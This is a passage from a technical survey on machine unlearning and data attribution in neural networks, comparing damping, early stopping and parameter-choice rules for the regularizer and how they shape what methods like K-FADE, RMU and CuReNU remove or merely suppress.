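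Using the identity in place of the inverse works less well when the test requires more than the correct sign. Lee and colleagues found that the gradient product at a single checkpoint had almost no correlation with retraining, while differentiating through short stretches of training scored 0.57 to 0.99 on the same subsets.

### Influence functions on large language models

The best-known negative result is from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and checked whether influence functions could find the training examples responsible for a behaviour.

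In one test, the fine-tuning data contained 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones. Llama complied with about 90% of harmful requests after training on this mixture and 0.5% after training on the harmless data alone, so the harmful examples clearly mattered. But the training example rated most influential on a harmful answer was rarely a harmful one. For Llama, it was harmful 0.3% of the time with LiSSA and 7.3% with DataInf, both of which approximate the inverse. Comparing the model's internal activations on the training example and the answer picked a harmful example 97.7% of the time.

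Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure: errors in the approximate inverse, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and a definition based on changes in weights, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. They consider the definition the most fundamental problem.

That objection is too strong for attribution. The influence score multiplies the predicted weight change by the gradient of the test loss, so a large change that does not affect the test loss to first order adds nothing to the score. The objection is stronger against damping, because the penalty λ‖δ‖² depends on the size of the weight change regardless of its effect on the outputs.

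The experiments may also be weak evidence about how a well-computed inverse would perform. On Mistral, the results for LiSSA and the identity were within 0.1 percentage points of each other in all nine test settings. LiSSA's inverse was therefore probably close to a multiple of the identity, which could result from heavy damping or too few iterations.

Later work is more favourable. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) reports that a better choice of layers, and of how to combine their scores, can apparently beat the default settings of Li and colleagues. In a more controlled test, Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models from scratch with and without sentences showing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions found those sentences.

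The methods succeeded on average, but results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples had the same pattern, compared with at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and the identity was consistently the weakest method. Ordinary keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, so part of the advantage of similarity methods may be that these tests reward finding similar text.

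### The regularizer inside each method

None of these substitutes removes the need for a regularizer. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic with curvature G. The BIF distribution is then Gaussian, with covariance (nβG + γI)⁻¹. If ℓ_i and φ are roughly linear near w*, with gradients g and g_φ, their covariance is

g_φᵀ(nβG + γI)⁻¹g = (1/nβ) g_φᵀ(G + [γ/(nβ)]I)⁻¹g

This is damping with λ = γ/(nβ), and Kreer and colleagues derive the same leading term. There are further terms from the curvature of the individual losses, which a filter on g cannot reproduce. The three approaches compare as follows:

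| Method | Multiplier of g_i, up to a constant | Equivalent damping |
|---|---|---|
| Local BIF | 1/[s_i + γ/(nβ)] | γ/(nβ) |
| K gradient steps of size η | [1 − (1 − ηs_i)^K]/s_i | about 1/(ηK) |
| Identity | 1 | infinite |

The damping in BIF can be very strong. For the CIFAR-10 comparison, Kreer and colleagues used γ = 10,000 and nβ = 200, which gives λ = 50, while the damping for EK-FAC was 10⁻⁸. For the Pythia comparison, λ was 62.5. In the CIFAR-10 classifier with a largest eigenvalue of about 498, a λ of 50 would keep the curvature correction intact only in the steepest directions.

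How much the choice of γ and nβ matters seems to depend on the model. On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues varied both over ranges that correspond to λ between 0.33 and 1,000, and the scores were stable as long as the sampler converged. On the language model, the scores were sensitive to the settings.

Stopping the sampler early adds more damping. In a direction with no curvature, the variance across independent runs after t steps is about [1 − exp(−γεt)]/γ. With the timing experiment's settings, the plain sampler would reach 53% of its final variance in such a direction after 500 steps.

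For methods that follow training, the number of steps acts as the regularizer. At the same learning rate, 100 steps of plain gradient descent correspond to about 305 times as much damping as 30,518 steps, so the short stretches that worked for Lee and colleagues were also heavily regularized. Ma and Nyarko found that accuracy rose quickly up to about 200 steps and then levelled off. At their preferred step size of 0.03, 200 steps correspond to a λ of about 0.17. They also had to add explicit damping because negative curvature would otherwise make the simulation unstable.

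SOURCE still has an advantage when the goal is to match retraining. It can calculate the damping strength, which people usually tune by hand, from the number of steps and the learning rate of the original run.

SOURCE also shows that a single λ can be the wrong description. Suppose a model learned the forget set early and then trained on other data with the same curvature. The later training shrinks the early change in direction i by a factor of exp(−ηKs_i). In the worked example, with eigenvalues 1, 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶, g = (1, 0.1, 0.001) and ηK = 1,000 in each stage, the response is about (1, 10, 1) after the first stage and (0, 0.0005, 1) after the second. Later training has erased almost all of the early change except in the flat direction. For data that a model saw early, projecting onto flat directions may therefore approximate retraining better than ordinary damping does.

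### Tracing a behaviour and removing it

The papers on BIF, MAGIC and SOURCE use these methods to trace outputs to data. Lee and colleagues, and Ma and Nyarko, do the same. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses BIF to track how influence changes during training. Yang and colleagues also delete examples and retrain, but they do not edit the trained weights.

BIF could in principle supply an edit. If φ is a weight w instead of a loss, then by the formula, removing the forget set changes the average of w by approximately Cov(w, L_F), where L_F is the forget loss. But the program would have to estimate this covariance for every weight. If γ dominates and the N draws are independent, the sampling error for d weights is about √(d/N) times as long as the update. With the two million weights and 400 draws of the CIFAR-10 comparison, the error would be about 70 times as long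 as the update. A score for one test question avoids this problem because it needs only the covariance between two losses.

Ma and Nyarko use their simulation only for scoring, but it already produces a change in the weights, so it would be easier to adapt to removal. Ordinary gradient steps have been used for removal for longer, both in the certified deletion of Neel and colleagues and in language-model methods such as NPO, SimNPO, RMU and ELM.

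## Whether the data can set the strength of the regularizer

Every regularizer has a strength, such as the λ in damping, the threshold in truncation, or the number of steps in an iterative solver. Numerical analysts have worked since the 1960s on *parameter choice rules*, which compute this strength from the data, but most unlearning papers use a constant instead.

### Four classical rules

Textbooks usually state these rules for Tikhonov's method. For damping, where δ_λ = (G + λI)⁻¹g, they take the following forms.

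Vladimir Morozov's *discrepancy principle*, from 1966, requires the user to know ε, a bound on the length of the error in g. It picks the λ at which the update fits the data about as closely as the error allows:

‖Gδ_λ − g‖ = τε

where τ is a constant equal to 1 or slightly larger. Because (G + λI)δ_λ = g, the left side is simply λ‖δ_λ‖.

*Generalized cross-validation*, which Gene Golub, Michael Heath and Grace Wahba proposed for ridge regression in 1979, does not need ε. It minimises

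‖Gδ_λ − g‖² / [Σ(1 − f_i)]²

where f_i = s_i/(s_i + λ) is the filter factor. The expression estimates how well the method would predict each entry of g from the others. It assumes white noise, meaning independent errors of equal size in every direction, and it needs many entries to work with.

The *L-curve*, which Per Christian Hansen made popular in the early 1990s, plots log‖δ_λ‖ against log‖Gδ_λ − g‖ for a range of λ. The curve is often L-shaped. On the flat arm, reducing λ improves the fit with little increase in the update's length, while on the steep arm the update grows quickly with little gain in fit. The rule is to use the λ at the corner.

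The *quasi-optimality* rule of Andrey Tikhonov and Vladislav Glasko picks the λ at which the update is least sensitive to λ. It minimises λ‖dδ_λ/dλ‖, the norm of a vector whose components have absolute value λ|g_i|/(s_i + λ)². The user supplies only a range of λ to search.

The rules disagree even on the three-direction worked example, with eigenvalues 1, 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶ and g = (1, 0.1, 0.001):

| Rule | λ | Update |
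|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy principle, ε = 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | (1, 9.0, 0.9) |
| Discrepancy principle, ε = 0.0001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | (1, 10, 900) |
| Generalized cross-validation | no clear minimum | none |
| L-curve | about 10⁻⁴ | (1, 9.9, 9.9) |
| Quasi-optimality | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | (1, 8.9, 0.8) |

Cross-validation fails here because three entries are too few. Its objective varies by only about 1% across all λ below 10⁻⁵. The quasi-optimality objective has a local minimum at λ = 1.2 × 10⁻³, but it is lower when λ is above about 0.06 or below about 10⁻⁹, so the λ it selects depends on the search range.

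An error of length ε in g can change the damped update by up to ε/λ. The discrepancy principle makes this bound equal to ‖δ_λ‖/τ, which does not shrink as ε goes to zero. The convergence theorem for Lavrentiev's method requires λ to shrink more slowly than ε, so it does not cover this choice of λ. The usual fix is to multiply the residual by λ(G + λI)⁻¹ before measuring its length.

### Rules that do not use the noise level

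Three of the four rules don't use ε. In 1984 Anatoly Bakushinskii proved that no such rule can be reliable in the worst case when the problem is ill-posed. If a rule uses only the measured data and its answer converges to the true solution whenever the error goes to zero, the problem must be well-posed.

To prove this, suppose a rule R computes an update from the measured g without using ε, and converges to the true solution as the noise shrinks. Exact data count as noisy data with an error below any ε, so R must return the true solution whenever g is exact. If noisy data for one solution are also the exact data for another, R must return the other solution. Since R converges as the noise shrinks, solutions with nearly equal data must then be nearly equal. This is Hadamard's stability condition, which an ill-posed problem violates.

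In the worked example, if g = (1, 0.1, 0.001) is exact, the solution is (1, 10, 1,000). If g is instead (1, 0.1, 0) plus an error of 0.001, the solution is (1, 10, 0). A rule that uses only g and G must give the same λ in both cases.

Strictly, the theorem does not apply to a finite system with a known matrix, where even λ = 0 gives an answer that converges as the noise disappears. But a forget set has a fixed amount of noise, and a convergence theorem does not determine which λ is best at that amount.

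The impossibility returns in finite dimensions once G contains errors too, as an estimated curvature matrix always does. Let the true curvature have eigenvalues 1 and 0, with g = (1, 0), so the pseudo-inverse gives (1, 0). If the second eigenvalue and the second entry of g both change to the same nonzero number η, the exact solution becomes (1, 1), however small η is. Bakushinskii's argument then applies without change.

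In practice, rules that ignore the noise level often work, because real noise is rarely the worst case. The condition for quasi-optimality comes from comparing two quantities. An error e_i in direction i changes the update by e_i/(s_i + λ), and it adds λe_i/(s_i + λ)² to the vector whose length the rule minimises. The second is λ/(s_i + λ) times the first, so the rule responds to errors in directions flatter than λ and almost ignores errors in steeper ones. It can therefore work if the flat directions always contain a fair share of the noise:

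Σ e_i²/s_i² over directions with s_i ≥ λ is at most (C/λ²) Σ e_i² over directions with s_i < λ

for some constant C and every λ in the search range. Stefan Kindermann and Andreas Neubauer proved in 2008 that quasi-optimality converges for Tikhonov's method under a condition of this kind.

Sampling noise in a forget gradient may well satisfy the condition. If the forget set has n examples similar to those used to compute G, the noise in direction i is about √(s_i/n). If the eigenvalues also fall like i^(−p) with p > 1, the left side is about (p − 1)/(p + 1) times the right side with C = 1, whatever λ is. However, the condition fails once λ drops below the smallest eigenvalue, because no flatter directions remain.

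A null-space component g_N adds a term of size ‖g_N‖/λ to the update at every λ, exactly as noise would, so quasi-optimality selects a larger λ, which suppresses the term. This choice is a mistake if g_N is a real part of the forget gradient.

### What the noise level means for an unlearning update

A developer could estimate the sampling error in g by splitting the forget set in half and comparing the two gradients. Even with a perfect estimate, the choice of λ depends on how the developer measures the error's length. In the worked example, a forget set of 100 examples gives errors of about 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001 in the three directions. The combined error has a length of about 0.1, nearly all from the first direction. With τ = 1, the discrepancy principle then gives λ ≈ 0.057 and an update of (0.95, 1.5, 0.02).

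Dividing each error and each component of the residual by √s_i measures them in the network's outputs, as in the underlying least-squares problem Jδ = y. The errors become 0.1 in every direction, and the principle gives λ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷, with an update of about (1, 10, 830). The two values of λ differ by a factor of about 270,000, though the data and the rule are the same. The second value suits this noise better, because the noise is a tenth of g in every direction, but it protects only outputs that resemble those used to compute G.

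Errors in the matrix are harder to deal with. Let the true curvature be G₀ and the estimate G = G₀ + E, where E stretches no vector by more than a factor h. The true update satisfies G₀δ = g, so Gδ = g + Eδ. The matrix error therefore acts like an error in g of length up to h‖δ‖, which depends on the unknown update. A generalized form of the discrepancy principle adds this term:

‖Gδ_λ − g‖ = ε + h‖δ_λ‖

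For damping, the left side is λ‖δ_λ‖, so

λ = h + ε/‖δ_λ‖

Even with a perfect gradient, λ must be at least as large as the error in the curvature. Mahdavi and colleagues reach a similar requirement from another direction. They bound the change in the update by

h‖g‖/[μ(μ − h)] + ε/(μ − h)

where μ is the smallest eigenvalue and h must be less than μ. Damping raises μ to μ + λ. The bound is loose: with λ = 10⁻³, h = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and an exact g, it comes to about 1,000 in the worked example, although the damped update is only about 9 long. After damping, it also compares two damped updates, so it leaves out the bias that damping introduces.

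*AIM* measures some h-like errors directly. It estimates the retain set's Fisher diagonal by subtracting the forget set's share from a stored total, and this estimate differs from a direct calculation on other images by 16–17% of its length. The matrix also changes during unlearning, and the cosine similarity between the retain set's Fisher diagonal before and after the update was 0.67–0.79. Even after the best possible rescaling, the old diagonal differs from the new one by 62–74% of the new one's length, though the paper calls the shift modest.

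Putting such errors into the formula for λ gives a poor value. If every eigenvalue is wrong by 16%, then h is 16% of the largest eigenvalue, and damping of that size would remove most of the curvature correction. Yet a uniform 16% error barely affects the update's direction and needs no damping. Because h is a single number, it cannot distinguish this case from one where the curvature in a few flat directions is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

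K-FAC's approximation errors are also systematic, so splitting the data in half will not reveal them. The quasi-optimality criterion may not detect them either, since an inaccurate matrix can give a stable but wrong update.

### Damping values in use

Published values for removal methods span at least twelve orders of magnitude:

| Method | Damping | Curvature it is added to |
|---|---|---|
| K-FADE | 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁸ | K-FAC or EK-FAC on the retain set |
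| LIBU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | Diagonal of squared retain-set gradients |
| Damped Newton baseline of Bui and colleagues | 10⁻³ | Hessian on the retained data |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 0.01 | Hessian of one client's loss |
| *AIM* | Mean of the diagonal | Diagonal Fisher matrix |

*Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Kudelya and Shirnin, 2025) introduces LIBU for a competition on removing sensitive text from language models. In related work on influence functions, Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue.

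The raw constants cannot be compared, because λ has the same units as G. If we multiply G by a constant c, then

(cG + λI)⁻¹ = (1/c)[G + (λ/c)I]⁻¹

so the same λ now does only 1/c as much damping. Summing the loss over a 1,000-token sequence instead of averaging it makes c = 1,000. Rescaling the weights has a similar effect. In LIBU even the batch size matters, because the method squares the gradient of a whole batch. If the examples' gradients are mostly independent noise, going from four examples per batch to six shrinks the measured curvature by a third, and an unchanged λ then damps more.

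A more useful comparison uses either λ divided by the mean eigenvalue or the sum of the filter factors, Σs_i/(s_i + λ), which is roughly the number of directions that keep their curvature correction. Neither changes if λ and G are multiplied by the same factor. In the worked example, the sum is 1.9 at λ = 10⁻³ and 0.8 under *AIM*'s rule. Few papers report enough of the spectrum to calculate either measure.

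Using the mean solves the problem of units, but it makes the damping strong. *AIM* also sets its learning rate to 10⁻⁵ times the mean m of the diagonal, so the size of each weight's change is

10⁻⁵ × g_i/(1 + F_i/m)

where F_i is the weight's Fisher entry. Any weight with F_i well below the mean moves by almost exactly 10⁻⁵g_i, whatever its curvature. A tenth of the mean is less severe: in the worked example it gives λ = 0.034 and an update of (0.97, 2.3, 0.03), in which the second component is the largest, as the curvature correction intended.

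Kudelya and Shirnin tried three values of λ, but they changed other settings at the same time. With λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, their OLMo model scored 0.354 on MMLU, below the competition's minimum of 0.371. With 8 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, it scored 0.482 and 0.483. The first run also used twice the learning rate of the third and six epochs instead of four. For a weight with almost no curvature, the step is the learning rate times g_i/λ, which was 40 times as large in the first run as in the third, a factor of 20 from λ and 2 from the learning rate. The small λ therefore probably explains much of the first run's low score, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

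Mahdavi and colleagues varied λ alone and found test accuracies of 70.9%, 70.3% and 70.9% at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They did not report how well the update removed the client's data at each value, so the similar accuracies do not establish that the method is insensitive to λ. The method's early stopping and its limit on the update's length could also hide the effect of changing λ. It is unclear how much the length limit matters, because the paper gives accuracy without it as 65.23% in the text and 70.99% in a table.

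### Choosing λ to agree with retraining

In data attribution, researchers can choose the λ with the best linear datamodeling score, which measures agreement with retrained models. Wang, Deng and colleagues did this with 50 retrained models per setting. The default values they took from earlier papers show how arbitrary the choice is: 10⁻⁵ for influence functions with an explicit inverse, 10⁻³ with LiSSA and 10⁻² with conjugate gradient.

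The threefold rise in score between λ = 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² came from the conjugate gradient version, which by default stopped after ten iterations. Early stopping therefore also regularized the answer, but the score still depended strongly on λ. The best value also varied between datasets and models.

Tuning λ changed a conclusion about another method, TRAK, which projects gradients onto a smaller number of random directions. The TRAK paper had unexpectedly found that keeping more directions could lower the score. Wang, Deng and colleagues traced this to weak regularization. With 8,192 directions, TRAK did badly at small λ, but when they tuned λ, more directions gave a better score.

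Retraining 50 models to choose one number is impractical for a large model, so they looked for a rule that needs only the trained one. Let v be the gradient of a test example's output, with components v_i in the eigenvectors of the empirical Fisher matrix. Define

t_k = Σ s_iv_i²/(s_i + λ)^k and ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃)

The rule computes ξ for a set of test examples, averages it, and picks the λ whose average is closest to 0.5.

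The number ξ measures how evenly damping treats the directions. Direction i has weight s_iv_i²/(s_i + λ), and c is the weighted standard deviation of the multiplier 1/(s_i + λ) divided by its weighted mean. Then ξ = 1/√(1 + c²). When λ is very large, the multipliers are nearly equal and ξ is close to 1. When λ is small, a few flat directions can have enormous multipliers, which bring ξ close to 0. A value of 0.5 means the standard deviation is √3 times the mean. In the worked example, with v = g, the rule gives λ ≈ 0.02 and an update of (0.98, 3.3, 0.05), so it damps more than quasi-optimality or the L-curve.

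The theory behind the rule justifies using ξ better than it justifies the threshold of 0.5. Wang, Deng and colleagues prove that raising λ improves a smoothed version of the score whenever a second quantity exceeds ξ. Computing that quantity requires retrained models, so they replaced it with 0.5, which worked in their experiments. They report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well, because ξ changes quickly with λ near those values. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the score may keep rising with λ after the condition fails.

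They also prove that the score rises as λ increases from zero, under several assumptions:

- The model sits at a minimum of its training loss.
- The squared components of a test example's gradient are proportional to the eigenvalues, within constant factors.
- A gradient average that depends on the retrained models has components that shrink slightly faster than √s_i, which is a weak relative of the Picard condition.
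- The effects of including each training example lie in the range of the matrix of training gradients.
- The smallest nonzero eigenvalue is small enough, and the undamped prediction points in the right direction.

They acknowledge that these assumptions do not always strictly hold.

In six settings, the rule chose a λ that scored much better than no damping and often came close to the best value in the sweep. Four of the settings used handwritten digits, two with logistic regression and two with a small network. The other two were an image classifier and a model of piano music. The rule also worked for TRAK, which the theory does not cover. Setting λ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues, such as the median, did not work consistently, so the spectrum alone was not enough and the gradient's components also mattered.

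The rule has two gaps for unlearning. First, the score is a rank correlation, which stays the same if every prediction doubles, so a good λ for attribution can still give an update of the wrong length. Second, the factor s_i in t_k removes any null-space component. If a developer used the forget gradient as v and computed the curvature on the retain set alone, ξ would not depend on g_N, even though g_N can dominate the damped update when λ is small.

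### Letting the step length set the damping

Bui and colleagues set the damping by a different principle: a longer step needs more of it, because the quadratic approximation gets worse with distance. Their method, CuReNU, takes a Newton step on the retained loss with a cubic penalty. It minimises

½δᵀHδ − gᵀδ + (L/6)‖δ‖³

where H is the Hessian on the retained data, g is minus the gradient there, and L bounds how fast the Hessian changes per unit of distance. If L is large enough, this expression plus the current loss is never below the true loss after the step, so lowering it is sure to lower the loss. Setting its gradient to zero gives

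(H + ½L‖δ‖I)δ = g

This is damping with λ = ½L‖δ‖. The step length ‖δ‖ also depends on λ, so the program searches for a λ that satisfies this equation, starting just above the value at which H + λI becomes positive-definite.

The test was to remove one of the ten classes from a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The network has 20,728 weights, few enough to compute the whole Hessian.

| Method | Length of update | Accuracy on removed class | Accuracy on retained data |
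|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 86.0% | 89.9% |
| Retrained model | none | 0.0% | 91.2% |
| Pseudo-inverse | 3,709 | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| Damping, λ = 10⁻³ | 839 | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| CuReNU | 0.36 | 1.4% | 88.7% |

The pseudo-inverse and the weak damping destroyed the classifier. CuReNU came close to retraining with an update thousands of times shorter.

The experiments used L = 5 on this dataset, which implies a damping of ½ × 5 × 0.36 = 0.9, or 900 times the baseline's. The pseudocode instead uses λ = 2L‖δ‖, which would give 3.6. If the code follows the pseudocode, the penalty is four times as strong as in the text.

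The table shows that a damping of 10⁻³ was far too small for this network and that the cubic rule produced a usable value. It does not show that cubic regularization is better than damping, because CuReNU took a single step here, and a damped Newton step with the same λ would have been identical. Bui and colleagues ran the damped baseline only at 10⁻³, although they searched over learning rates for other methods.

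The rule replaces λ with L, which the user still has to choose. Bui and colleagues set L to 5, 50, 80 and 400 on their four datasets. They say computing the exact value is infeasible and suggest raising a guess until the method converges. In an additional test on the clothing data, they advise an L of about 70, 14 times the value in the main experiment, to keep the guarantee valid.

Even so, L may be easier to choose than λ. When damping dominates the curvature, ‖δ‖ is about ‖g‖/λ, and substituting this into λ = ½L‖δ‖ gives

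λ ≈ √(½L‖g‖)

A 100-fold error in L therefore changes λ by only a factor of 10. This would explain why CuReNU's results hardly changed across the values of L tested. λ also grows with the gradient, so the damping adapts to the size of the removal.

### The stochastic version

CuReNU took over 6,000 seconds on the small network, about a hundred times as long as retraining. For larger models, Bui and colleagues use CuReNUS, which approximates each step with five iterations of gradient descent on small batches. The main text prints the iteration as

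δ ← δ − η(Hδ − g)

apart from a small random perturbation of g. This has no cubic term, so only stopping early would regularize it. The pseudocode in the appendix does include the term, as L‖δ‖δ, which is twice the derivative of the penalty in the text.

Early stopping probably provides most of the damping, even if the code includes the cubic term. Five steps of size η correspond to damping of about 1/(5η), and the paper sets η to the learning rate used in training. The last column of this table gives the step length at which L‖δ‖ would equal the damping from early stopping.

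| Model and dataset | L | η | Damping from early stopping | Step length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, clothing | 5 | 0.01 | 20 | 4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.001 | 200 | 4 |
| Llama-2, news topics | 80 | 0.0001 | 2,000 | 25 |
| Llama-2, TOFU | 400 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.5 |

On the clothing data, the reported update had length 0.38, about a tenth of the length needed. The pseudocode also has a branch for large gradients, which steps along the gradient by a distance that depends on L. In that branch, curvature affects the length of the step but not its direction.

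With so much implicit damping, CuReNUS should behave much like gradient descent on the retained data. But it reduced accuracy on the removed clothing class to 0.1%, while the paper's gradient descent baseline left it at 84.7%. In an appendix, Bui and colleagues report that adding a small negated gradient from the forget set helped, since it keeps the model from staying at its original weights. This may explain the gap. If the reported runs included that gradient, the forget data may account for more of the difference than the second-order method does. The language-model results all come from CuReNUS, so they are weak evidence that the cubic rule can choose λ at that scale.

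### Testing the edited model

For output suppression, a developer can choose λ more simply, without a noise level or retrained models. They can compute the update at several values of λ, scale the updates so that each changes the retained outputs by the same amount, and test the edited models on held-out examples of the behaviour and on text unlike the retain set. With K-FAC, trying additional values of λ takes little computation.

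The choice then depends on which tests the developer runs and how much loss of ability is acceptable. In the competition that Kudelya and Shirnin entered, the run with the weakest damping removed personal information best of the three, but its MMLU score was below the organisers' minimum. A lower minimum could have made that run acceptable with the same model, forget set and retain set.

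## Whether the regularizer or the data determines what is removed

A developer who tries several values of λ learns which edited model is acceptable, but not why the models differ. To separate the effect of the regularizer from that of the data, we can ask how much the result would change if we replaced one and kept the other. We can partly answer this from the curvature matrix, without new experiments.

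### The resolution matrix

Suppose a true update δ* satisfies Gδ* = g, and the gradient we measure is g + e, where e is an error. Damping then returns

δ = Rδ* + (G + λI)⁻¹e, with R = (G + λI)⁻¹G

Geophysicists call R the *resolution matrix*. If R were the identity, the result would be the true update plus amplified noise. Otherwise each entry of the result combines several entries of the true update, weighted by the corresponding row of R.

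R is diagonal in the eigenvector basis of G, with the filter factors f_i = s_i/(s_i + λ) as its diagonal entries, but it usually isn't diagonal in the coordinates of individual weights. The worked example has eigenvalues 1, 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶. If the second and third eigenvectors each mix the same two weights equally, and λ = 10⁻³, then the computed change to either weight is 0.455 times its own true change plus 0.454 times the other's. The data determine the sum of the two changes fairly well but barely constrain their difference.

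*Spatial distribution of interstellar dust in the Sun vicinity* (2010) credits the idea to a 1970 paper by the geophysicists George Backus and Freeman Gilbert. *Space-Varying Iterative Restoration of 2-D Inversion Models Computed from Marine CSEM Data* (2022), on electromagnetic surveys of the seabed, notes that R approaches the identity as the regularization goes to zero. If G has a null space, R instead approaches a projection that removes the null-space component.

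The trace of R, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures how many directions the data determine. Atmospheric scientists call it the degrees of freedom for signal, after a 2000 textbook by Clive Rodgers. In *Laboratory study of mineral dust optical properties* (2026), the trace is 8.07 for nine unknowns, because the measurements barely constrain one particle diameter. David MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) uses the same sum to count the parameters that the data determine better than the prior does.

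In the worked example with λ = 10⁻³, the trace is 0.999 + 0.909 + 0.001, or about 1.9 out of 3, so the regularizer determines the other 1.1.

The trace weights all directions equally, although the forget gradient may be much larger in some than in others. To first order, the damped step raises the forget loss by gᵀδ = Σf_ig_i²/s_i, so each filter factor f_i has a weight of g_i²/s_i. In the worked example these weights all equal 1, and damping keeps 1.9/3, or 64%, of the rise that the unregularized step would give. If g were (1, 0, 0), damping would keep 99.9% of the rise, and if g were (0, 0, 0.001), it would keep only 0.1%. The trace is 1.9 in all three cases.

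### What the trace leaves out

The forget set has no effect on R. *Multi-Frequency Inversion of Meridional Flows Using Wave-Simulation-Based Sensitivity Kernels* (2026), which estimates flows inside the Sun, likewise notes that the rows of its resolution matrix depend on the physics and the regularization, not on the measurements. Solar physicists have equations for the physics, but a developer has to estimate G, usually from the retain set. The "directions fixed by the data" are therefore those in which the retain set's curvature exceeds λ.

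An error in G can raise the trace while making the update worse. If K-FAC estimates the second eigenvalue as 1 when it is really 10⁻², the trace at λ = 10⁻³ rises from 1.9 to 2.0, but the second component of the update falls from 9.1 to 0.1. Something similar could happen on a large scale in K-FADE. Its Wikipedia sample could determine at most 3.4% of the directions in one feed-forward matrix, by the earlier count of nonzero eigenvalues. K-FAC's independence assumption adds curvature in many of the other directions, which raises the trace without any new data.

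The trace also doesn't account for g_N, the null-space part of the forget gradient. Suppose the third eigenvalue is exactly zero and λ = 10⁻⁶. The update is then (1, 10, 1,000), and its third component is g_N/λ, so doubling λ would nearly halve the update. Yet the trace is 2.0, the highest value it can have, so judging by the trace alone, λ would seem hardly to matter.

Finally, R describes weights, but a developer cares about behaviour, and the choice of λ can affect one behaviour much more than another. If a behaviour has gradient b, the update changes it by about bᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g. In the worked example, the change for b = (1, 0, 0) is about 1 for any λ below 0.01. For b = (0, 0, 1), it is 1,000 without damping and 1 at λ = 10⁻³.

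### Equal forget scores with different side effects

Papers on unlearning usually report how well the method removed the behaviour and how much the retained outputs changed. Those two numbers do not determine the update. In the worked example, the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 1,000) are perpendicular, yet each raises the forget loss by 1 to first order and changes the retained outputs by the same amount, δᵀGδ = 1. Only tests on other kinds of text could distinguish them.

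McKinney and colleagues found that K-FADE, RMU and ELM reached nearly equal forget scores on WMDP but changed outputs on the Alpaca instructions differently. ELM slightly changed nearly all of its answers, with few extreme cases. RMU radically changed a small group of answers, and K-FADE had a similar group of extreme cases but disturbed typical answers less.

The methods also caused different kinds of damage. Models edited with K-FADE or RMU produced gibberish on some prompts that mentioned viruses or hacking. K-FADE's worst cases concerned cell biology, virology and genetics more than particular diseases. The model edited with ELM lost some of its ability to program and gave irrelevant replies to simple C programs.

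McKinney and colleagues attribute K-FADE's pattern to its forget set of virology papers, which would make the pattern an effect of the data. But RMU comes from the paper that introduced WMDP and presumably used the same documents, so the forget set alone can't explain why the two methods differ. They also use different losses and different retain sets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the regularizer either.

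Even a score based on retraining can miss large differences between models. The forget-quality test uses only prepared answers, not the text that a model writes. With 5% of the TOFU authors removed, the test could not distinguish K-FADE's model from a retrained one. But when McKinney and colleagues asked for the genre of one forgotten author, the retrained model answered "horror" and K-FADE's model produced broken repetitions of the author's name. SimNPO gave a fluent answer despite its lower forget quality.

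K-FADE's answers about the authors it was supposed to keep had also deteriorated. Their overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.61, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. The overall utility scores differ by only 0.03, so they hardly reflect this deterioration.

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on several hundred small experiments, gives a simpler example. A model may stop naming Paris as the capital of France because it has lost that fact or because it no longer handles the word "capital" properly. Unlearning the fact about Paris also weakened the model's knowledge that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The effect was very weak in languages with other alphabets, so the model had probably lost something about the English word.

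The project's main remedy was to change a weight only where the step that weakens the unwanted answer would also improve the model's performance on the retained text. This rule is a regularizer because it freezes some weights, but the retained text determines which ones. In methods like this, what is removed cannot be cleanly attributed to either the regularizer or the data.

### Suppression and removal

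McKinney and colleagues briefly trained the unlearned models on other text, and nearly all of the biology accuracy returned. Even Wikipedia text was enough to restore it in models unlearned with RMU or ELM. K-FADE resisted training on Wikipedia text better, but not training on related scientific papers.

Wikipedia text probably did not teach the models so much specialised biology so quickly. Most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights, so the updates suppressed it rather than removed it. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* draws the same conclusion from a much wider range of methods. A model that had never trained on the material would not learn it this way, so the speed of recovery is a useful test of whether an update matches retraining.

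K-FADE's partial resistance may come from its curvature matrix. The loss on Wikipedia text has almost no gradient in the directions where it is flat, so training on such text can't easily reverse changes made in those directions. Optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient, such as Adam, weaken this protection. If this explanation is right, a smaller λ should make the edit more resistant to training on Wikipedia but not to training on related papers. McKinney and colleagues report the test at only one value of λ.

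Adding K-FADE's stored update to the retrained weights lowered the biology accuracy again, and by more than re-adding the other methods' updates did. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the extra training had revived the old mechanism instead of building a new one.

### When the retrained model is not unique

If removal means matching a retrained model, a regularizer can still help define the target. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, study models with enough weights to fit all their training data exactly. Suppose a linear model has two weights. The retain set is one example with input (1, 0) and target 1, and the forget set is one example with input (0, 1) and target 2. The trained weights (1, 2) fit both examples.

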